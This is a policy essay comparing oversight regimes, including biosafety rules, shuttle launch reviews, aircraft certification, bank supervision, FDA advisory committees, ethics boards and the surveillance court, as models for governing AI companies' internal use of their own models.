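A virologist needs approval to work with a dangerous virus even if she never publishes or sells anything. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI models need similar controls while their developers use them internally. They looked at several industries and concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they judged most like AI in how fast and widely harm can spread and how irreversible it can be. All three are subject to rules on assessing risk, sharing safety information and limiting access inside the organisation.

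They use these to develop a proposal for AI companies. A developer would test a model before internal use, restrict who may use it and for what, and share critical information with selected government agencies. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise its use. The board resembles a local biosafety committee, and it would have the same weakness if the company chose its members and nobody outside checked its work.

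Biology supports the central claim that outsiders can regulate what happens inside a laboratory before there is any product. The comparison is less convincing on containment. Researchers can still study a pathogen when a P4 laboratory isolates it from nearly everything. But a company uses an AI model internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, all of which require access to the company's computers. Strict isolation would remove much of the benefit, so the company will be under constant pressure to loosen it.

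Hazards are also harder to classify in AI than they were in recombinant DNA research. In 1976 a researcher could name the source of the DNA and the host before starting an experiment, and those facts determined the containment level under the guidelines. An AI developer cannot determine a model's abilities from its training plan. Gain-of-function research is a closer comparison because its outcomes are also uncertain in advance, and its definitions have caused disputes for over a decade. Safety evidence also stays useful for longer in biology. Thousands of experiments used the same K-12 strain, so a reassuring result in 1979 was still useful years later, whereas a reassuring test of one AI model may reveal little about its more capable successor.

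NIH could enforce its rules because laboratories needed its grants, while frontier developers raise money from investors and customers. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in exchange for information about internal models. These offers might partly replace control over grants, but only while developers cannot easily get the same benefits elsewhere.

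The biologists also had less to lose by waiting. The 1974 moratorium lasted about seven months, and no company's income depended on the work at the time. Stix and colleagues expect automated AI research to produce a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading developer's models help it extend its lead. A developer would then give up a lot by pausing for seven months, and one that paused voluntarily could resume whenever it chose. An AI review body would need a way to make competitors wait too. The early biologists managed this by agreement among a small number of laboratories.

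AI has also created a gap in the biological rules. The July 2026 policy applies when a researcher plans to make a dangerous agent that she designed on a computer, but it does not ban purely computational design unless foreign countries, institutions or people of concern take part. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor this area. Until the rules change, a researcher could use an AI model to design such an agent and face federal review only when she proposed to make it.

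## Case reports: spaceflight, aircraft certification and banking

Biosafety committees mostly decide whether research may begin, while NASA, aircraft regulators and bank supervisors have to keep making decisions about systems in regular service, under pressure from schedules and waiting customers. In the three main cases here, review failed even though it had several layers, somebody had the power to refuse, and people largely followed the procedure.

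### Four levels of review before a shuttle launch

The Space Shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. On 28 January 1986 hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. To investigate the accident, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman.

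NASA reviewed every flight at four levels, starting with the contractors at Level IV.

| Level | Who certified the flight | What they knew about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters | Several engineers were worried, but the company's certificate did not mention the problem |
| III | The booster project manager at NASA's Marshall centre | He knew about damage on earlier flights and considered it acceptable |
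| II | The shuttle programme manager in Houston | Nobody had told him about the restriction on launches or the waivers |
| I | NASA's head of space flight, about two weeks before launch | Nobody had told him either |

After the Level I review, a management team took over for the last 48 hours and met the day before launch to deal with anything new.

Since 1982 NASA had listed the booster joint as Criticality 1, which meant it had no backup and its failure could kill the crew. In July 1985, after Marshall found damage to a backup O-ring in another joint, Lawrence Mulloy, its booster project manager, put a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, which he could do without telling the higher management levels, Levels I and II.

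NASA also required projects to report every in-flight anomaly to Level II, which should have brought the problem to the top, but the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The Rogers Commission went through several inches of paperwork from Challenger's readiness reviews and found no mention of the problem. The upper levels relied on what the lower ones sent them, so requiring four signatures instead of one added little protection.

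### The teleconference

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. Thiokol's engineers asked for a discussion, and 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a telephone conference at 8.45 on the evening before launch.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, explained that rubber hardens in the cold and might seal the joint too slowly. When asked to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, though Boisjoly had seen much less soot from that flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

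Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it, which in practice gave Thiokol a veto.

The company asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching without polling the engineers.

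When Thiokol rejoined the call, Mulloy's boss asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Later that night, Mulloy and his boss called the Level II manager about rough seas in the booster recovery area. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a Level III matter that Thiokol and Marshall had settled. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. He could have done so, since NASA had called off a launch attempt the previous day because of crosswinds.

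Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a rule for rocket launches under which controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The rule works only if the person with the objection is asked and nobody has talked them out of objecting beforehand.

The burden of proof had also changed. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that they could not have proved this, because five of the joints held even on the day of the accident. Evidence of a one-in-five chance of disaster is enough to stop a launch if the rule requires proof of safety, but not if it requires proof of danger.

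### Misconduct or habit

The Rogers Commission blamed the way NASA made the decision to launch Challenger. Those at the top did not know about the engineers' objections, and no rule required every level of management to consider a waiver. Managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their own engineers to please a major customer.

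The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records in the National Archives and concluded instead that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. Her summary of the findings, *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), reports that the managers had followed every launch rule. The engineers who objected that night had themselves recommended earlier flights despite the recurring damage. Some engineers supported the launch, and all but two thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed. If the managers had believed the launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F, much warmer though still below the engineers' limit.

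She calls her own explanation the normalisation of deviance. The design did not allow for any O-ring damage. When the first damage appeared, the engineers studied it and accepted it because they decided that a second ring would hold if the first failed. They compared later damage with what they had already accepted, so the limit kept rising. By mid-1985, when erosion was occurring on every flight, they took it as evidence that they understood the joint. NASA's insistence on numbers made this worse, because past data could justify a flight but an engineer's worry did not count as evidence under the rules without data to support it.

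The two explanations conflict less than Vaughan suggests. The Rogers Commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The explanations differ mainly on whether anyone broke a rule on the night before the launch. The Level II manager testified that critical problems had to be reported to him, but after years of accepting erosion, Mulloy may have sincerely believed that this one was no longer critical. This affects the remedy. NASA could respond to rule-breaking by replacing the managers and enforcing the rules better, but better enforcement would not have helped if the managers had followed the rules.

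After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint, appointed new directors at three of its centres and created a headquarters safety office, though without direct authority over safety staff at the centres. It then flew 87 missions without a major accident. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had returned to schedule pressure, a safety organisation that did not speak up and the acceptance of known faults. Engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, this time without the photographs of the wing they had asked for. The Board also thought that no one was accountable for a readiness review when everyone signed it.

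The Board's agreement with Vaughan isn't independent confirmation of her explanation. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents.

### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design in the United States, but it does not have enough staff to check every part. According to World of Aviation, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the work. They examine designs and approve them on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. These employees often know the aircraft better than any government inspector could.

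The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) explains that MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, although every MAX had two. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Neither crew could regain control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

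Software that acted only when both sensors agreed would have been a simple form of layered review, and a false reading from one sensor could not have triggered it.

The committee's final report lists what Boeing kept from the FAA and the airlines. Krisher (2020) reports that the company did not disclose that MCAS used a single sensor, or that a warning of sensor trouble did not work on most of the aircraft. It also concealed that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to MCAS, and had considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

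Business Jet Traveler notes that Boeing was not legally required to share the test result. It also reports that the committee found several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have improved safety. The FAA had delegated the work to these representatives and also relied on them to report problems with it.

Democratic staff wrote the House report and had political reasons to be hard on Boeing and the FAA. But the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee was also critical. Its staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), by the Transportation Department's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification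 process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, partly because the agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model.

The FAA could have grounded the aircraft at that point. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries already had.

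Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties for hiding safety-critical information. The FAA must approve each authorised representative, and it is illegal for supervisors to put improper pressure on them. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the approval of a critical design feature. These changes address what went wrong with MCAS, but Congress kept the system of delegation.

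A later accident suggests that direct government review has limits too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts. Since 2019 the FAA had insisted on issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself. But Boeing's workers had made no record of removing the bolts, so the FAA's inspectors had none to check. In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of these certificates.

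### Resident supervisors in banks

The largest American banks have government examiners working inside them all year. The examiners can read internal reports, question staff and attend meetings, and the government pays them from fees it charges the banks. This avoids two of the FAA's problems, because the examiners don't work for the bank and don't have to wait for it to volunteer information. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision began as an agreement among those being supervised and became legally binding only later. Some people now propose similar resident evaluators for AI companies.

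Examiners can also respond to problems with increasingly severe measures. Suppose they discover that a trading desk reports its losses two days late. They first write to the bank and set a deadline. If the bank misses it, they can lower its confidential rating, which may prevent it from buying other banks. They can then issue a formal order that courts can enforce, and after that impose fines, remove executives or limit the bank's growth. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the limit in 2025. As a last resort, the authorities can close a bank.

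Intermediate sanctions are the most useful. A supervisor who can only write letters or close the bank will mostly write letters, because closing a large bank may harm the people she is supposed to protect. The bank knows this and can ignore her. A limit on growth costs the bank money every month without endangering its depositors, so she can credibly threaten to impose it.

Examiners who spend years in one bank may come to see its problems as its managers do, much as NASA's engineers got used to eroded O-rings. Agencies rotate examiners partly for this reason. Even attentive examiners may not act quickly enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

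### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed nine days later. Its supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), relied heavily on private audit firms to inspect banks, and the banks chose and paid those firms. This resembled the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that FINMA also carried out many inspections itself.

FINMA had ample warning of the problems at Credit Suisse. In a review published in December 2023, it said it had inspected the bank 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and made 382 demands for action, 113 of them over risks it classed as high or critical. During those years the bank spied on former executives, lost about $5 billion when the investment firm Archegos failed, and had to close funds worth $10 billion that it had built around the finance company Greensill. FINMA ordered changes to the bank's governance, restricted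 some of its business and required it to hold more capital. The bank's managers changed repeatedly, but the problems continued.

Credit Suisse ran out of time when its customers stopped trusting it. They withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022, and a second run began in March 2023. On 15 March the authorities announced that the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later they arranged its emergency sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs. Meeting the requirements was a poor guide to whether customers would leave their money in the bank.

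FINMA blamed its limited powers. It could not fine banks, and it asked for that power and for a law making named senior managers responsible for particular areas. FINMA had just lost a major bank, so it had an obvious reason to say its powers were too weak. In 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's managers, but it also criticised FINMA for a 2017 concession that made the parent bank's capital look stronger than it otherwise would have. FINMA had therefore used some of its existing powers in the bank's favour. A fine might have helped, but there is no way to know whether managers who ignored so many other measures would have responded to it.

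### Evidence that layered review can work

Such cases give a biased picture because investigators study disasters in great detail, while bank supervisors keep most of their successes confidential. Commercial aviation offers a better test. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person, in well over 100 million flights. If the chance of a worse accident had been 3 in 100 million per flight, there would have been only about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 million flights without one. The record therefore shows that the risk was very low. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion could not show the same for nuclear weapons.

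Aviation's safety record is the result of certification, better engines, training, air traffic control and the investigation of every serious accident, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially and with some protection from punishment, so the industry learns about problems that have not yet killed anyone. But a warning helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it. The long run without a major US airline crash ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come very close to each other 85 times at the same airport in just over three years before the collision.

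Since the 1980s, researchers have studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that have few accidents despite dangerous work. They call them high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they credit:

- leaders who consistently put safety first
- several independent channels for communicating and deciding
- authority for the people closest to a danger to respond at once
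- continuous operation and training
- learning from near misses as well as accidents
- simulation of possible failures

Toyota gives its assembly-line workers local authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a cord that any worker can pull to stop the whole line, and nobody may punish her for pulling it. Boisjoly had no such authority and could only try to persuade his managers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to recover, however well people manage them. Tamuz and Harrison (2006), in *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, apply both this theory and high-reliability theory to practices such as having a second person check a patient's medicine. A high-reliability theorist would value the second check as a backup, while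 a follower of Perrow would ask whether it made the procedure more complicated or the first person less careful.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) objects that this research confuses reliability with safety. MCAS illustrates the difference, because the software reliably did what Boeing had designed it to do, which was dangerous when the sensor was wrong. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings are also of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft every day and can practise until the work is routine. NASA had flown the shuttle only 24 times before Challenger's last flight and was still learning how the vehicle behaved.

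Another problem is that people apply the list in hindsight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board measured NASA against similar features and found that it fell short, but only after the accident. NASA had safety offices, several channels of review and a strong belief in its own standards, so an assessor in 2002 might have rated it well. A fair test would have independent assessors score many organisations first and then count their accidents over the following years.

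### The cases on the five tests

| Test | Challenger | 737 MAX | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Engineers and Marshall knew of the danger; the top two levels did not | The FAA relied on Boeing, which withheld important facts | FINMA knew about most of the problems |
| Authority | Either of the top two levels could have stopped the launch | The FAA could refuse certification or ground the aircraft | FINMA could order changes or close the bank, but not fine it |
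| Independence | Weak: Thiokol depended on NASA's business | Weak: Boeing employed many of the reviewers | Stronger, though the bank paid its auditors |
| Time | About 15 hours, ample for a postponement | Years before certification; over four months between the crashes | Years of warnings, then a few days |
| Means of stopping | Worked the day before | Worked once the FAA used it | Uncertain: closing the bank might have spread the panic |

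The Columbia review could do much less than the Challenger review, which began the evening before launch, when NASA could still cancel the flight. By the time the Columbia review began, the shuttle had launched, foam had hit its wing, and any rescue or repair would have been difficult and uncertain.

No single reform would have worked in all these cases. A direct line from Boisjoly to the launch director would probably have saved Challenger's crew. For the 737 MAX, the most useful change would have been a duty to disclose the test results, together with reviewers not paid by Boeing. Credit Suisse's supervisor already had most of the information it needed. It needed to impose burdensome measures on the bank while customers still trusted it, and to accept the criticism that would follow if the bank survived.

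## Statistics on committee decisions

Counting all of a committee's decisions avoids the bias of studying only those that ended in disaster. Researchers and auditors have done this for drug advisers, research ethics committees, a secret court and the boards that approve software changes. Their counts are fairly good evidence of how often a committee refuses and whether others follow its decisions, but much weaker evidence of whether those decisions were right.

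### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before a difficult decision, it can convene a committee of outside experts, who usually hear the evidence in public and then vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote, just as the US government did not have to follow the advice of the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb.

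*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees between 2010 and 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on whether to approve a new drug. They voted in favour 149 times, voted against 66 times and tied four times.

| Vote on a new drug | FDA's action after one year | FDA's action by November 2022 |
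|---|---|---|
| In favour | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | Did not approve 58 of 66 (88%) | Did not approve 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because committees voted twice on eight of the drugs, and the researchers dropped the first vote.

The FDA rarely approved a drug within a year of an unfavourable committee vote, but it eventually approved a third of the drugs that received one. Among the approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have emerged during those two years. But the FDA usually did not reconvene the committee, so the advisers who had objected could not say whether any such evidence answered their objections.

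In an earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) looked at 376 voting meetings on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 per cent of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. This seems to contradict Daval and colleagues, who found that the FDA was more often the more lenient when the two disagreed.

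The two studies contradict each other mostly because they measured FDA decisions at different times. According to Daval and colleagues, the earlier study followed each product for only one year. After one year, their own figures for new drugs include 22 cases in which the FDA had not approved a drug the committee favoured, and eight in which it had approved one the committee opposed. The FDA was therefore stricter than the committee in 73 per cent of the disagreements, almost the same share as in the earlier study. By November 2022 the two numbers were five and 20, so most of the FDA's apparent strictness was due to slow approvals.

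Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA disagreed with an advisory committee more often when the committee was divided, and more often over safety measures than over approvals. The safety result is based on only 27 meetings, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

Frequent agreement does not prove that the committees influenced the FDA, because the advisers may have predicted what the agency was going to do anyway. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might organise a meeting in a way that favours the decision it wants. FDA staff publish their own assessment before each meeting, so researchers could find the cases where the staff and the committee disagreed and count how often each view prevailed.

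The FDA has also consulted its advisory committees less often. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the decline as a strategy to avoid outside scrutiny before controversial reversals. The counts cannot establish a motive, and the FDA may also hold fewer meetings because they take a lot of work to prepare. The FDA nearly always follows its committees' advice, but they have little effect if it consults them on so few new drugs.

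### Research ethics committees

Research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, have authority that the drug advisers lack. A study on human subjects generally cannot begin until a board approves it. Congress required these boards in 1974, after the Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease.

Studies at several hospitals used to need approval from a review board at each hospital, so researchers could compare the boards' decisions on the same protocol. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes an observational study of care at 43 clinics for military veterans. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a shortened review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

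These boards cannot all have been right. Each decided only for its own clinic, so together they did not provide layered review. The board that considered the study too risky kept it out of one clinic and had no effect on the other 42.

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) gathered the published studies of American institutional review boards. It found ample evidence that boards differ in their procedures, speed and decisions, but could not establish how well the boards protect participants.

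Twelve years later, the government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found the same gap. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that two federal agencies oversee about 2,300 boards and check whether they follow the rules, but neither had assessed whether the reviews protect anyone. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. At that rate, they would need about 17 years to inspect every board, even if they never visited the same one twice.

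GAO ran a more direct test in 2009, when its investigators sent a protocol for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, which have no ties to the institutions doing the research. One board approved it and later closed. This shows that such a failure can happen, but three boards are too few to show how common it is. The true share of boards that would have approved the device could be anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent.

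In 2023 GAO recommended that the agencies examine ways to measure the boards' effectiveness, such as using more mock protocols or having boards audit each other's decisions. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented because the agencies consulted experts and held public meetings, although they adopted no new measure. After half a century of compulsory review, nobody knows how much harm the boards have prevented. The amount could still be large, since injuries that never happened because a board improved a study can't be counted.

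### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may secretly wiretap or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power. The judges normally hear only from the government. Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp because for years official figures showed that it approved more than 99 per cent of applications.

The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), told the Senate that those figures covered only final applications. The government normally sends a draft at least seven days in advance. A lawyer on the court's staff looks for weaknesses and writes an analysis, and the judge indicates whether she is likely to approve. The government can then add facts, ask for less or drop the application. Over three months in 2013, 24.4 per cent of matters changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Walton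 cautioned that it was partly a matter of judgement which changes were substantial and whether the court had caused them.

The US government now publishes counts of both final and proposed applications to its surveillance court. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) reported 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and modified eight. The courts' administrators counted 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. Of these, the court granted 157 (61 per cent) as requested, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely.

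The figures vary from year to year. In 2024 the court modified about 20 per cent of 352 applications, refused 4 per cent in part and refused none completely, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The office counts an order as modified if, for example, the judge shortened the surveillance or required the government to report back. It does not count cases in which the government only added facts to its application, so the figures leave out some of the court's influence.

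A change of counting method can also look like a change in behaviour. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected 26 applications in full in 2017, compared with 21 in the previous four decades or so. The newer figures include proposals that the government abandoned after a warning from the court, but the older figures may not, so the comparison may exaggerate how much stricter the judges became.

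The modifications show that the judges read the applications closely, but they could not tell whether the facts in them were true. The FBI had promised to ensure that they were. After the court complained about errors in 75 applications, the FBI introduced the Woods Procedures in 2001. The agent in charge of a case must keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor must certify that the file is complete.

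The Justice Department's inspector general began to audit these files after finding serious errors in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. WRVO puts the number of significant errors or omissions in the Page case at 17. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) then examined 29 other applications that the court had approved. The FBI could not find files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts. The Justice Department later reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court, and considered four of the errors material. An FBI inventory also found missing or incomplete files for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

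Before a judge approved each application, FBI supervisors and lawyers, Justice Department lawyers and the court's own staff had reviewed it, and a senior official had signed it. But nearly all of these reviewers relied on facts that one agent had collected. The supervisor was supposed to compare those facts with the documents, but the files generally held no evidence of how thoroughly she had done so. One careless agent could therefore make every later check fail.

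The audit does not show how many people the government wrongly put under surveillance. Most of the errors may have been trivial, but the department that assessed them had an interest in calling them trivial. Nobody has published what the judges would have decided if they had been given correct facts.

### Change approval boards

Software companies often require someone other than the author to approve a change before it goes live. Some send significant changes to a change advisory board, whose members work outside the team that wrote the code. This example is the closest of the four to daily work at an AI company.

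*State of DevOps 2019* (2019), by the Google research group DORA, surveyed nearly 1,000 people who work with software. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups if their organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve changes. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because slow delivery is one of the criteria for the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that requiring such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

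DORA also found support for one reason the boards may not help. More approvals make releases rarer, so each release contains more changes. Suppose one change in a hundred has a serious fault. A team that releases every change separately will usually know at once which one broke the system. If it holds 20 changes for a monthly board meeting, the release has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one fault, and the team must search all 20 to find it. The board helps only if it catches enough faults to make up for this.

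A survey cannot show that the boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after software releases go wrong, so troubled companies would have more boards even if the boards helped, and the survey could miss that benefit. It also relies on people's descriptions of their own employers.

DORA recommends that a teammate review each change, with automatic tests and limits on, for example, how much a change may add to costs. Its guidance page, *Streamlining change approval*, gives the same reasons for avoiding outside boards. A teammate is less independent than an outsider but knows the code much better. This is probably a good trade for an ordinary update that the company can reverse in minutes. It is less clearly a good one for releasing a downloadable AI model, because the company cannot take the model back and the survey measured everyday failures, not rare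 disasters.

### Interpreting a high approval rate

A committee that approves 98 of every 100 final proposals may be rubber-stamping them, or applicants may have fixed or withdrawn the weak ones beforehand. The same uncertainty arises when people approve nearly every permission request from an AI agent. It is possible to tell which explanation is correct, but only with data beyond the approval rate.

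| Evidence | If scrutiny is weak | If applicants correct proposals beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between draft and final proposal | Few, or only to the wording | Many, on points the committee is known to care about |
| Errors that testers plant in proposals | Most get through | The committee catches most |
| Outcomes when refused proposals go ahead later or elsewhere | About the same as for approved ones | Worse than for approved ones |

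No single row of the table is enough to judge how well a body reviews requests. The surveillance court changes a large share of the applications it receives, which suggests it is not a rubber stamp, yet it approved applications with hundreds of factual errors. Reviewers can be strict about the terms of a request and still have no way to check the facts behind it.

Evidence on what happens after a refusal is the hardest to get, because a proposal that a committee stops usually produces no outcome. Drugs are a partial exception, since researchers could compare the safety record of the 20 drugs that the FDA approved after an unfavourable vote with that of the drugs its advisers supported. The comparison would be imperfect, because the evidence for some of the 20 may have improved between the vote and approval.

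Planting errors in the submissions a committee reviews is the most direct way to measure how many hazards it misses, but a reliable estimate requires many errors. If a committee misses 30 per cent, testers need about 80 planted errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Testers could plant that many over a few years at an ethics board that reviews hundreds of protocols a year. For a committee that decides on ten AI releases a year, they would have to use invented cases or past releases.

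### The cost of delay

Review takes time even when the committee approves everything. Stanford Law School's commentary *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consulting firm's advice that companies set up at least seven separate bodies to oversee their use of AI. If a project needs approval from four bodies in turn, it will spend about two months waiting for meetings if each body meets monthly, and about six months if each meets quarterly. *A Paralysis Prescription* also argues that each body will assume another has done the careful checking, the same shirking that Sagan described among guards.

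In the veterans' study, Green and colleagues reported that staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on ethics approval alone, for research that changed nobody's treatment. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) likewise concluded that review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. Since 2020, federal rules have required a single board to review most government-supported health research that involves more than one institution.

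Delay also harms people who never appear in the committee's files. If a new drug would save 1,200 lives a year, each month of review leads to about 100 preventable deaths. A committee that approves a harmful drug can expect public criticism, but the families of people who died waiting may never know that a drug was under review. Committees therefore have a reason to take longer than they should.

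On the other hand, the Stanford commentary accepts that a hospital or bank may want to slow decisions down, as long as it does so deliberately. The value of a delay depends largely on what people learn during it. The FDA's advisers voted to postpone decisions on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until the results of clinical trials arrived. Those results would have been relevant evidence, but the FDA approved both drugs without waiting. The surveillance court's seven days give its lawyers time to ask questions, and the government can skip the wait in an emergency. By contrast, leaving a finished and tested software change in a queue until the next board meeting does not make it safer.

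The value of waiting is easy to calculate from estimates of the costs and probabilities. If a month's delay costs a company €2 million and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that would have cost €100 million, it saves €5 million on average and is worthwhile. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the average saving is €1 million, which is less than the delay costs. The company will get this calculation wrong if it leaves out harm to other people, and a competitive market gives it a reason to do so.

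## Experiments on people who deliberate and people who review machine output

Experimenters who write the case for a group to decide know the right answer, so they can count how often groups get it wrong. Researchers can't do this with the records of drug advisers and the surveillance court. But the participants in these experiments are mostly students or online volunteers, who spend an hour or two on a decision that hardly affects them.

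### Facts that only one member knows

One reason to let a committee talk before it votes is that its members know different things. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person sees two facts against the suspect and one in his favour, and so leans towards guilty. If they vote at once, they convict him unanimously. If they first share what they know, they find three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

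Psychologists call this a hidden profile. As the jury theorem shows, more voters in the same position would not help. The group has to exchange facts. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups do so.

In one experiment, university students had to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. The students read about the candidates, privately recorded a preference, handed back the descriptions and then discussed the choice in groups of four.

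In 18 groups, every member had read everything, and 83 per cent of them chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member had read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each member had read a different two, so together they could have listed all eight. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that the others might have different information.

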